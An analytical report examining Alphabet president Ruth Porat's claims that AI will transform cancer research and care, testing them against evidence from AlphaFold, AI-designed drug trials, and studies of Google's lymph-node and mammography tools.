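# Ruth Porat's claims for AI in science and healthcare, and the evidence for them

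## What Porat says AI will do for science and medicine

Ruth Porat is president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and its main company, Google. She was chief financial officer of the investment bank Morgan Stanley before taking the same job at Google in 2015. According to Fortune's profile *Ruth Porat*, she took her current titles in September 2023, handed over the finance post in July 2024, and now oversees Alphabet's venture funds, experimental businesses and property. She also represents the company abroad and in Washington. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Google’s Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI’s impact on communities*, credits her with leading Google's decisions on the physical infrastructure for AI and calls her a "key face" of its relations with governments.

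Since at least 2019, Porat has argued publicly that AI will speed up science, catch disease earlier and spread good medical care more evenly. She bases part of her case on her own experience. Doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer in 2001 and again in 2004, and she credits her recovery to early detection and her care at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. She says that AI will improve early detection and that most patients cannot get care as good as hers.

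### The argument in four parts

Porat gave the fullest version of her claims on 31 May 2025 in Chicago, at the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), a professional society for cancer doctors. The edited text of the speech, *AI breakthroughs are bringing hope to cancer research and treatment*, starts from economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, one whose effect comes from its spread through the whole economy. She lists only the steam engine, electricity, the internet and AI. The steam engine began as a pump for mines and had its full effect only when people put it into ships, trains and factories. She therefore argues that the uses matter more than the invention, and she expects the uses of AI to bring benefits in four areas.

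Porat says AI will bring economic growth, citing estimates in the trillions of dollars. She also says it will advance science, by which she means drug discovery and the early detection of disease. Her main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. For the delivery of care, she describes AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of tasks using other software) that find clinical trials to suit a particular patient or draft the paperwork for an insurer's approval. She also describes tools that summarise test results and write up notes.

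The last area is cybersecurity. Porat told the oncologists that breaches of American healthcare data had hit a record the year before and had affected more than 80% of the population, and that people can die when an attack delays a hospital's work. Three months later, she gave central bankers at the Jackson Hole symposium in Wyoming a more concrete example. Porat (2025), in *AI breakthroughs are transforming industries, from healthcare to finance*, described Big Sleep, a DeepMind agent that searches for unknown flaws in software and that, by her account, caught one just before attackers could use it.

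The comparison with steam supports the medical claims less than it seems to. If the value of a general-purpose technology lies in its applications, calling AI one is no evidence that any particular application works. Software that reads pathology slides needs its own evidence, separate from that for software that writes discharge notes. The comparison also doesn't show when the gains will arrive. At Jackson Hole, Porat herself said that economists' estimates of the gains differ greatly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how AI will spread and what industries will do with it.

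### "Why not?" and "democratize"

Porat repeats the phrase "Why not?" in these talks, and it was also the title of the ASCO speech. It comes from a story about Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. (ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reported that he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet in August 2026.) When Hassabis set out to predict the shapes of some 200 million known proteins, a scientist asked him how that could be possible, and he replied "why not?" Porat told the story again in June 2026, in a talk that became the podcast episode *Unlocking AI’s Potential with Ruth Porat*, from the Economic Club of New York. In that version, the sceptic objects that a doctoral student needs four years to work out the shape of a single protein.

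Porat turns the reply into a rule for any unsolved problem. She asked the oncologists why they should not imagine early detection everywhere and the best care as the norm. In New York she used the same question to defend long-term investment. Her argument generalises from one success. Hassabis's team could compare a predicted protein shape with shapes that laboratories had already measured. Researchers have no known result to compare with a proposed cancer drug's predicted effect, so they have to give the drug to patients and wait.

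Porat got the word "democratize" from Clifford Hudis, her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering and later ASCO's chief executive. When she learned of Google's work on detecting metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread from where it began), she called him to ask whether it was as important as she hoped. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CFO Cites Cancer Experience to Explain AI Optimism* (2024) reports the account she gave at Davos on 16 January 2024, in which Hudis told her that no other technology could democratize healthcare. She means that a patient far from a leading hospital should get judgement as good as the one she got. In New York she said that results should not depend on a patient's zip code. The gap is real. Lake (2026), in *Google’s Ruth Porat survived cancer twice*, cites the American Cancer Society's finding that Black women are about 38% more likely than white women to die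 of breast cancer, though slightly less likely to get it. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, who interviewed Porat in New York, extended the point to rural India, home to 900 million people by his count, arguing that a $10,000 machine might reach villages that a doctor will not.

Porat has given two versions of Hudis's remark. At Davos, in New York and at a Fortune summit in October 2026, she said he had called AI the only way to democratize healthcare. Speaking to ASCO, his own organisation, she said he had called it "a critical part" of doing so, and she kept that milder wording in the LinkedIn post that OncoDaily reproduced in *Ruth Porat Discusses Google’s AI Initiatives in Cancer Research and Care*. He may have said both, but the claims differ, because "a critical part" leaves room for insurance, staff and drugs. Porat acknowledged at ASCO that treatment matters too, saying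 that faster scans could save lives if "paired with more widespread delivery of treatment".

### From "still early" to a cure "in our lifetime"

Porat's claims about cancer have also changed. In October 2019 she wrote a careful post for Google's blog, *Breast cancer and tech...a reason for optimism*, which ASCO pointed its members to. She wrote that Google was "still early on" in developing the technology, and that the best results came when medical professionals and software worked together. She also wrote that mammograms miss thousands of cancers a year and produce thousands of worrying findings that turn out to be harmless or low-risk, and that doctors cannot easily tell the cancers they need to find from those unlikely to do further harm. This matters for any promise of more detection, because an AI that finds more harmless cancers adds treatment without adding benefit. Porat did not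 mention this problem in either her ASCO speech or her Jackson Hole speech.

At Davos in 2024 she was bolder and spoke of a level of diagnosis "better than what specialists can do". In the ASCO speech she returned to humans and AI working together. She was also restrained about cures with the oncologists, telling them that AI was "not a panacea", that she hoped to make cancer "manageable" for more people, and that prevention and cure were the ultimate goal. In the LinkedIn post she added that AI "will not cure cancer on its own". Twelve weeks later she told the central bankers that AlphaFold "can help find cures for cancer in our lifetime". In October 2025, on a panel in Riyadh with the Saudi investment minister and the head of Barclays, she dropped the word "help" and said, "We should be able to cure cancer in our lifetime" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google President Ruth Porat*).

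In May 2026 she spoke at an event held by the business magazine Fast Company during Google's annual developer conference. According to the summary that the website CEOInterviews.AI attached to its transcript, *The New Rules of AI* (2026), Porat and the president of Memorial Sloan Kettering both expect cancer to be conquered in our lifetime, with some cancers eradicated and others made manageable. Because the wording is the website's, the summary is weaker evidence of what she said than the Riyadh quotation.

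Porat seems to promise somewhat more when her listeners know less about oncology, but there are exceptions. She also asked the oncologists why not bring the word "cured" to millions of people. And Lake reports that she talked about early detection and survival rates to a business audience at Fortune's Most Powerful Women Summit in California on 12 October 2026. Her promise is imprecise across the talks. Helping to find cures is a smaller claim than curing cancer, and patients whose cancer is manageable still have the disease. She also gives no date by which the forecast could be proved wrong, only "in our lifetime".

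### The risks she concedes

Porat also talks about what could go wrong. At Jackson Hole she said companies and governments need to deal with the safe use of AI, its demand for energy and the labour transition. She also told the bankers there that hospital doctors who use Google's tools to search for treatments still take each case to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who decide together, because AI is "not a replacement for judgment". At the Economic Club on 17 June 2026 she said that "jobs will be destroyed" and that moving people into new work would take public policy as well as company training schemes. She also called AI a tool and said it was still up to humans to decide what to do with its findings.

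In October 2026, Porat said the industry must "marshal every ounce of energy we have" to deal with governance, and listed financial, model and build-out risks. *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race* (Brady, 2026) quotes her warning that without collective work on the downside there will be no chance to capture the upside.

Hinchliffe, who was in the room in New York, still thought that Porat "mostly emphasized the upside". Porat did make concessions, but most of them concern jobs, electricity and money, and give a listener little help in judging whether a particular medical tool works. She came closest to addressing this at the Fast Company event, when the interviewer asked why Google had been slow to release a chatbot. She said that models were hallucinating, or stating false things as fact, and that a parent who asks in the middle of the night about Tylenol for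 a feverish child needs the right answer.

### What Alphabet has at stake

Porat is also raising money for Alphabet's capital spending and defending that spending. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, up from $91.4 billion in 2025. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, reports that Porat confirmed the company will spend "significantly more" in 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell below zero for the first time in its two decades as a public company, and it fell further in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, put third-quarter capital spending at $51.4 billion and calculated that Alphabet would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion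 by the end of December to meet its plan. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

Investors are uneasy about Alphabet's spending. Its shares dropped more than 6% the day after it raised its spending forecast in July (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicts that cheaper Chinese models will destroy much of the capital going into American AI. Porat answers that customers want more computing capacity than Alphabet can supply, and that it is "illogical" to see that much demand and no return. When her interviewer at the Fast Company event asked how she justified the spending, she listed advances in science and healthcare among the benefits that Alphabet needs the computing capacity to deliver.

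Google also has a smaller, more direct interest. It worked with ASCO to build a guidelines assistant, which answers doctors' questions from treatment guidelines 80 to 90 pages long. Porat praised the assistant in her ASCO speech and urged the audience to try it. Hudis, whom she cites for the claim about democratizing healthcare, was by then running ASCO. This does not make Porat wrong, and Hudis knows far more about cancer care than most people who talk about AI, but it is a reason to want evidence that does not depend on either of them.

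### What would count as evidence

Porat and her colleagues mostly offer counts of users or scans, such as the roughly 1 million eye scans she cited in October 2026. These counts show that people use a tool but cannot show that anyone is better off for it.

A retrospective study tests an AI system on past cases whose outcomes are known. It can show that the system finds disease in those records, but not what happens once doctors and patients act on its output. Sunny Jansen, a technical programme manager at Google, told Linton (2022), in *How AI can help in the fight against breast cancer*, that such studies "don't necessarily represent how AI works in the real world". In the same interview, Sally Friedewald, a breast-imaging specialist at Northwestern University, cautioned that older software for reading mammograms had helped in some settings but had not raised cancer detection in the United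 States overall.

In a reader study, doctors judge the same images with and without AI help, outside routine care. This can show whether AI makes them faster or more accurate, but not whether the gain would hold in a busy clinic, where patients depend on the answer and most scans are normal. A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians by chance to use the AI or not, so researchers can attribute differences to the AI, but only in the outcomes they chose to measure. Google and Northwestern designed one around the time from screening to diagnosis. A shorter wait is valuable, but it doesn't show that patients live longer.

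Porat's promises are about health outcomes, meaning results that matter to the patient, such as survival or preserved sight. Measuring an outcome shows how patients fared, but showing that AI made the difference requires a fair comparison group. Survival rates are especially misleading here because doctors count them from the date of diagnosis. For example, a woman may have a cancer that will kill her at 70 whatever anyone does. If doctors find it when she is 66, she survives four years. If an AI finds it when she is 63, she survives seven years and counts as a five-year survivor, even though she lives no longer.

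## AlphaFold, new drugs and the hope of curing cancer

AlphaFold is Porat's main evidence that AI speeds up science. She told the oncologists in May 2025 that it had solved "a decades-long problem", and that DeepMind had covered more than 200 million proteins in months. She said 2.5 million scientists were using AlphaFold. A year later, the figure was 3.5 million, according to the website summary of her Fast Company interview, *The New Rules of AI*.

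She also repeats praise for AlphaFold without saying who gave it. In Riyadh in October 2025, Lichtenberg reported, she said people had described AlphaFold as "the greatest contribution to drug discovery in our lifetime". At the Economic Club of New York eight months later, her wording was "one of the greatest". She also said there that Hassabis's team had cracked the problem and won the Nobel Prize within four years of starting, but DeepMind began the work in 2016 and the prize came in 2024. The praise matters much more than this minor error, because she uses it to link predicting proteins to curing cancer.

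### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories measure shapes by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. This can take years, and it doesn't work for some proteins. For about half a century, scientists tried to work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone.

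AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, starts by searching databases for a protein's evolutionary relatives (similar sequences from other species) and lining them up in a table. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. Positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart on the chain.

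A neural network then processes this table alongside a second one, which holds its estimates for every pair of amino acids. It passes information between the two tables over 48 rounds. It also compares distances among three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network turns the estimates into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, and adds the side chains. The program then feeds the result back through the network a few times to refine it.

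AlphaFold also estimates its own error. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, where a score above 90 means the prediction is very reliable and a score below 50 often means the region has no fixed shape. Another score estimates how well the program has placed each part of the protein relative to the rest. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold on nearly all human proteins in 2021, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90.

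DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured protein structures. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, its typical error along the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best team's error was almost three times as large. It is fair to call the problem "solved" for single proteins, although AlphaFold predicts only the final shape, not the steps by which the chain folds.

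Porat's claim about "mapping" 200 million proteins is less well supported, because the structures are predictions of uneven quality. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds roughly 250,000 entries. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts one shape per protein, without the drugs and partner molecules that can change that shape in a living cell.

Porat told the oncologists that she hoped AlphaFold would help scientists understand how mutations alter proteins. AlphaFold 2 does this poorly on its own. Changing one amino acid barely changes the table of related sequences it uses, so the predicted shape often stays much the same even when the mutation severely impairs the protein. DeepMind built a separate system, AlphaMissense, to estimate which mutations do harm.

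### Who may use it

Porat says Google chose to "open source" AlphaFold. This is true of AlphaFold 2. Anyone, including a drug company, may use the code, the trained model and the database of predictions.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, is not freely available for all uses. It predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs, so it matters more to drug designers than earlier versions. DeepMind at first offered it only through a website with a daily limit. Scientists protested, and six months after the announcement DeepMind released the code on terms that forbid commercial use. It supplies the trained model to academics on request. Buntz (2026), in *Google Cloud’s Shweta Maniar on moving life-sciences AI from research to reality*, describes the website as a tool for noncommercial research and lists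 open or publicly available alternatives, including OpenFold, Chai-1 and the Boltz models.

Isomorphic keeps its newest system, the drug design engine IsoDDE, proprietary. Google has tightened its terms as the technology has moved closer to making drugs.

### What it has done for research

Google DeepMind funded a 2025 study by the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, of what AlphaFold's users had achieved. The group found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that clinical papers were about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold. The study was observational, and laboratories that adopt a new tool early may have been more productive anyway, so AlphaFold may not account for the whole 40% difference. A citation in a clinical paper also does not mean that the research has led to a treatment.

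Researchers who used AlphaFold did more experiments, not fewer. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with raw X-ray data from about 100 crystals. Many of the predictions matched the data closely. Even so, the parts that AlphaFold scored as most reliable had about twice the error of good measured structures, and around 10% of those parts were wrong enough to mislead a drug designer. Researchers therefore use a prediction as a starting point and then measure the details that matter.

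Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, got a more encouraging result. They used a computer to fit hundreds of millions of molecules into two human receptors, once with AlphaFold's predicted shapes and once with measured ones, then made the most promising molecules and tested them. For these two proteins, the predicted shapes were as good a guide as the measured ones. With either, about half of the molecules tested on one receptor attached to it, and about a quarter did on the other. The test covered only the first step of drug discovery, finding a molecule that attaches to the target protein.

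Later work tested systems that predict the structure of a protein and a drug together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins so that a drug should no longer have been able to bind, and found that AlphaFold 3 and its rivals often placed the drug in the same pocket anyway. This suggests that the models had partly memorised familiar pairs instead of learning the physics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) gives results from Isomorphic's February technical report on its newer system, IsoDDE. On the structures least like the training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly the molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make.

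### From a shape to a medicine

Knowing a protein's shape helps mostly at the start of drug development. Researchers choose a protein to target, find a molecule that binds to it, and adjust the molecule until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and does not poison animals. Phase 1 trials then test safety and dose in a small group of people. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, puts the whole process at up to 15 years and $2.6 billion.

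Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 8% of drugs entering phase 1 won approval, after an average of 10.5 years. For cancer drugs, the rate was about 5%. Across all drugs, phase 2 had the lowest success rate, at 29%.

AI-discovered drugs seem to do better than other drugs in phase 1 trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 such drugs, compared with about half of drugs in general. In phase 2 they counted four successes among ten drugs, a sample too small to show an advantage. Bilodeau warns that the early lead may not last. If AI-discovered drugs kept their phase 1 success rate but did no better than other drugs afterwards, the share that wins approval would rise from about 8%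 to about 13%.

Better drug design helps less in phase 2 trials because many drugs fail there even though they hit their target as intended. The target does not matter enough in the disease, and researchers could not have learned that from its shape. Verge Genomics used AI to find a candidate treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

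Isomorphic Labs is Alphabet's most direct attempt to turn AlphaFold into medicines. Hassabis founded it in 2021, and it works with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. According to Fortune (2026), its partnerships partly target protein mutations common in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancers.

Isomorphic Labs has been slower to reach patients than Hassabis predicted. In 2025 he said the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that he moved the date to the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that he later told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work.

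On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs raised another $5 billion, some of it from Alphabet. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, counts this round and one in May as the year's two largest investments in biotech. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease and said it would use the money to move its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It did not name a first drug or say when it would treat its first patient.

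Other companies are much further ahead. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result justifies a larger trial but does not settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial.

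Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer still to approval. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. Stein Gold led a phase 3 trial comparing it with a rival pill, deucravacitinib. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to her *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). The American drug regulator, the FDA, should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

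AlphaFold appears to have played no part in either drug. Insilico had chosen the rentosertib molecule before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. Nimbus and its software partner Schrödinger designed zasocitinib from measured structures of its target, mainly with physics calculations, so calling that drug "AI-discovered" exaggerates AI's role. Insilico did use a structure predicted by AlphaFold in a separate project on liver cancer. Within 30 days, and after making only seven compounds, its researchers found a molecule that bound to the target. The molecule was an early lead, far from ready for patients.

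Calling AlphaFold "the greatest contribution to drug discovery in our lifetime" implies that the contribution has already been made, but no approved drug yet supports that claim. This doesn't show that AlphaFold has contributed nothing. A drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction in 2021 would normally still be years from approval, and chemists use the predictions in many small ways that nobody records.

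### What it would mean to cure cancer

Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and doctors can already cure some of them. Most testicular cancers are curable even after they spread, and about nine in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia survive. A daily pill gives many patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia a nearly normal lifespan, though it doesn't remove the disease. Other cancers, including most that have spread to distant organs, usually become resistant to each treatment. When Porat says "We should be able to cure cancer in our lifetime", she could mean a cure for every type, for most patients, or for many more patients than now.

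The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* reports that the US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, avoiding about 4.8 million deaths, and credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Goddard and colleagues (2024) modelled five common cancers from 1975 to 2020 and attributed about 80% of the avoided deaths to prevention and screening. The fall in smoking alone accounted for more than half. But for breast cancer, the disease Porat had, treatment accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths avoided. New drugs can therefore save many lives, but a forecast that rests on drug discovery leaves out prevention and screening, which have saved more.

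Google's best-known result in cancer treatment is still at the laboratory stage. In October 2025, Google and Yale University released Cell2Sentence-Scale, a model that represents a cell as a list of its genes ordered by activity, so that a language model can process it as text. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. They simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and the model picked out silmitasertib, which companies had already tested against cancer for other reasons.

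The team then tested it on human cells of a type that the model had not seen in training. Silmitasertib alone had no effect, but combined with a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein, it made the cells display about 50% more of the markers that immune cells detect. This is a real discovery, because the model proposed an effect that the researchers had not found in earlier publications and the experiment confirmed it. But the experiment was done in a dish, and nobody yet knows whether the combination would shrink a tumour in a patient.

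In June 2026, Porat gave the Economic Club of New York another example. She said that after a "super exciting breakthrough in pancreatic cancer" a couple of weeks earlier, she had asked Google's chief medical officer why people weren't hearing more about AI's part in such advances. He replied that people should talk about the benefit to humanity and not the tool. She did not name the breakthrough. The most likely candidate is daraxonrasib, a pill from Revolution Medicines that blocks RAS, the protein whose mutations drive most pancreatic tumours. If so, it is a poor example, because the company's chemists started from a natural compound and improved it using measured structures, and there is no sign that AI was central to the work.

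### How fast could cures come?

Many drug researchers think that biology and trials will limit how fast new drugs arrive, however good AI becomes. Cells and animals take time to respond, and a trial that measures survival has to follow patients until enough time has passed to see who survives. The wait is long for early breast cancer, which can return a decade after surgery. According to Newsroom America's summary of a December 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promises AI-driven cures within a decade, while Pfizer's Chris Boshoff describes AI spreading gradually through drug development.

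Optimists can reply that people have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do in research. Few biologists in 2018 expected a program to predict most protein shapes within two years, and AI has since improved faster than forecast in mathematics too. An AI that understood disease well enough to pick better targets would improve the odds in phase 2, where drugs now fail most. Dubach, who writes a blog on AI and finance, calls the more modest hope that better structural models will do this "plausible but unproven". Trials can also go faster than usual. Covid-19 vaccines went from a published virus genome to authorisation in under a year, because governments paid for stages to overlap and infections were so common that results came quickly.

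Cancer trials rarely have that second advantage, so the objection is strong against a promise of cures within ten years. It is weaker against Porat's "in our lifetime", which leaves a middle-aged listener time for two or three full rounds of drug development at today's speed. Her forecast depends more on whether AI can help researchers deal with tumours that differ from patient to patient and evolve to escape treatment. AlphaFold's success at predicting the shapes of proteins is little evidence either way, and Isomorphic's cancer drugs will not begin to test this until phase 2.

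## AI that looks for cancer and eye disease

Porat's claims about diagnosis are easier to test than her forecast of a cure, because Google has built the tools she describes and researchers have published studies of them. Her examples are tools for finding cancer in lymph nodes, reading mammograms, and checking eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes.

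### Lymph nodes under the microscope

Porat told the oncologists in May 2025 that a Google model had halved the time pathologists spend on each slide and helped them find small metastases "with far greater accuracy". The model, LYNA (Lymph Node Assistant), divides a scanned slide into small tiles, estimates how likely each is to contain tumour, and outlines suspicious areas for the pathologist to check.

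Both claims come from a reader study by Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*. Six pathologists read the same 70 slides twice, at least four weeks apart, once with LYNA's outlines and once without. Their time fell by about half only on the 19 slides with micrometastases (deposits between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across), from an average of 116 seconds to 61. They saved 19% on slides without cancer and no clear amount on slides with larger metastases. In ordinary practice, about three-quarters of these slides show no cancer and only 5% to 10% show micrometastases, so Steiner and colleagues estimated an overall saving of about 20%.

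With LYNA, the pathologists found 91% of the micrometastases, compared with 83% without it. This cuts the number missed by nearly half, which may be what Porat had in mind, but it means eight more found in every hundred. Accuracy on the other slides did not change significantly. Porat was right that pathologists using the software did better than either did alone. All the authors worked for Alphabet. The task was also artificial, because the pathologists saw slides in isolation and could not order the special stains they would use in a hospital.

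Surgeons take these lymph nodes from patients who already know they have cancer, and pathologists examine them to see whether it has spread. Porat was therefore wrong to present this work as early detection. *Applying Deep Learning to Metastatic Breast Cancer Detection* (Stumpe and Mermel, 2018) correctly describes the examination as part of staging, which helps doctors choose between treatments. Small deposits also affect those choices less than they once did. In a trial that Galimberti and colleagues reported in 2018, women with only micrometastases did about as well over ten years whether or not surgeons removed the rest of the lymph nodes in the armpit.

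Stumpe and Mermel wrote that researchers still had to measure LYNA's effect on real clinical work and on patients. Google does not appear to have published such a study or brought LYNA into routine care. Other companies have got further. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2024) tried a rival tool in routine work at a Dutch hospital, where pathologists who had it needed fewer special stains, which saves money. The trial did not test whether patients did better.

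### Mammograms

At Fortune's summit in October 2026, Porat mentioned Google's work on detecting breast cancer early. Lake, the reporter, adds that the company's model beat radiologists at this task, with a false-negative rate 9.4 percentage points lower in the United States and 2.7 points lower in Britain. These figures come from a retrospective study, McKinney and colleagues' *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020).

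McKinney's team ran the model on old mammograms and compared its readings with the radiologists' original ones. The British sample covered almost 26,000 women, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI*. The American sample, which produced the larger figure, had only about 3,000 women and contained more cancers than a normal screening clinic would see. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and the 2.7-point gain was measured against the first reader. The researchers also simulated the whole British process with AI as the second reader. This arrangement did about as well as two humans and reduced the human second reader's work by 88%.

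Outside scientists objected that they could not check the result. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, criticised the team for not publishing its code. They also complained that much of the data was licensed and hard for other researchers to get, as MIT CSAIL's *Op-ed* explains. McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, answered that sharing medical images widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients. This is a good reason to keep the scans private but a weaker one to withhold the code. Google also wanted to protect the model from attack, according to iStart's *Google's AI cancer-spotting claims under microscope*.

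The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of another company's system. The system was Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, so that many needed only one radiologist. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

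The trial mainly compared rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was meaningfully worse by this measure, and it showed that it was not. Lund's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", goes further than that result. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without, with no increase in false alarms.

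MASAI is still much stronger evidence than any study of Google's own system, because the AI affected the care of real patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said the trial was limited to one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The researchers also did not record ethnicity or measure long-term outcomes.

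### Google's system in British screening

Google published two large studies with the National Health Service (NHS) in March 2026. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran an updated model on 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016 and checked what happened to the women over the next 39 months. The model flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings. But its recall rate, the share of women who would be called back for more tests, was higher, at 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

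The team then ran the model at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it would have recalled 11% to 12% of women, more than twice the human rate, because the researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from years earlier. They raised the threshold, but the model still recalled more women than the first human readers did. A hospital that installed such a system without adjusting its threshold could send many healthy women for unnecessary tests.

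Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how doctors would respond to the AI's results. In British screening, a panel makes the final decision when two readers disagree, and at some centres whenever either reader wants to recall the woman. In the study, 22 readers, working in pairs, judged 8,732 such cases from a set of about 45,600 women. With AI as the second reader, the process found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two humans. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the model's advantage had disappeared.

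Part of the reason is that the panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, call these mistakes by the panels and say the AI needs to explain itself better. That is only partly fair, because the panels had some reason to distrust the AI. Experts knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked the right place.

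The clear gain was in readers' time, which Warren and colleagues estimated would fall by 36% to 44%, even though the panels would have more cases to settle. This matters in Britain, which has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Susan Thomas, a clinical director at Google, told O'Hare in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that this was the first rigorous test of doctors and AI working together "in a clinical setting". But the readers were judging old cases, and their decisions did not affect any patient's care. EDITH, a British trial comparing several AI tools at 30 sites, should provide better evidence.

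### Cancers that did not need finding

Finding more cancer helps only if the extra cancers would have done harm. Some breast tumours grow so slowly that the woman would die of something else without ever noticing them. Doctors call finding such a tumour overdiagnosis. Ryser and colleagues (2022) estimated that about one in seven breast cancers found by screening American women every two years from age 50 to 74 is overdiagnosed.

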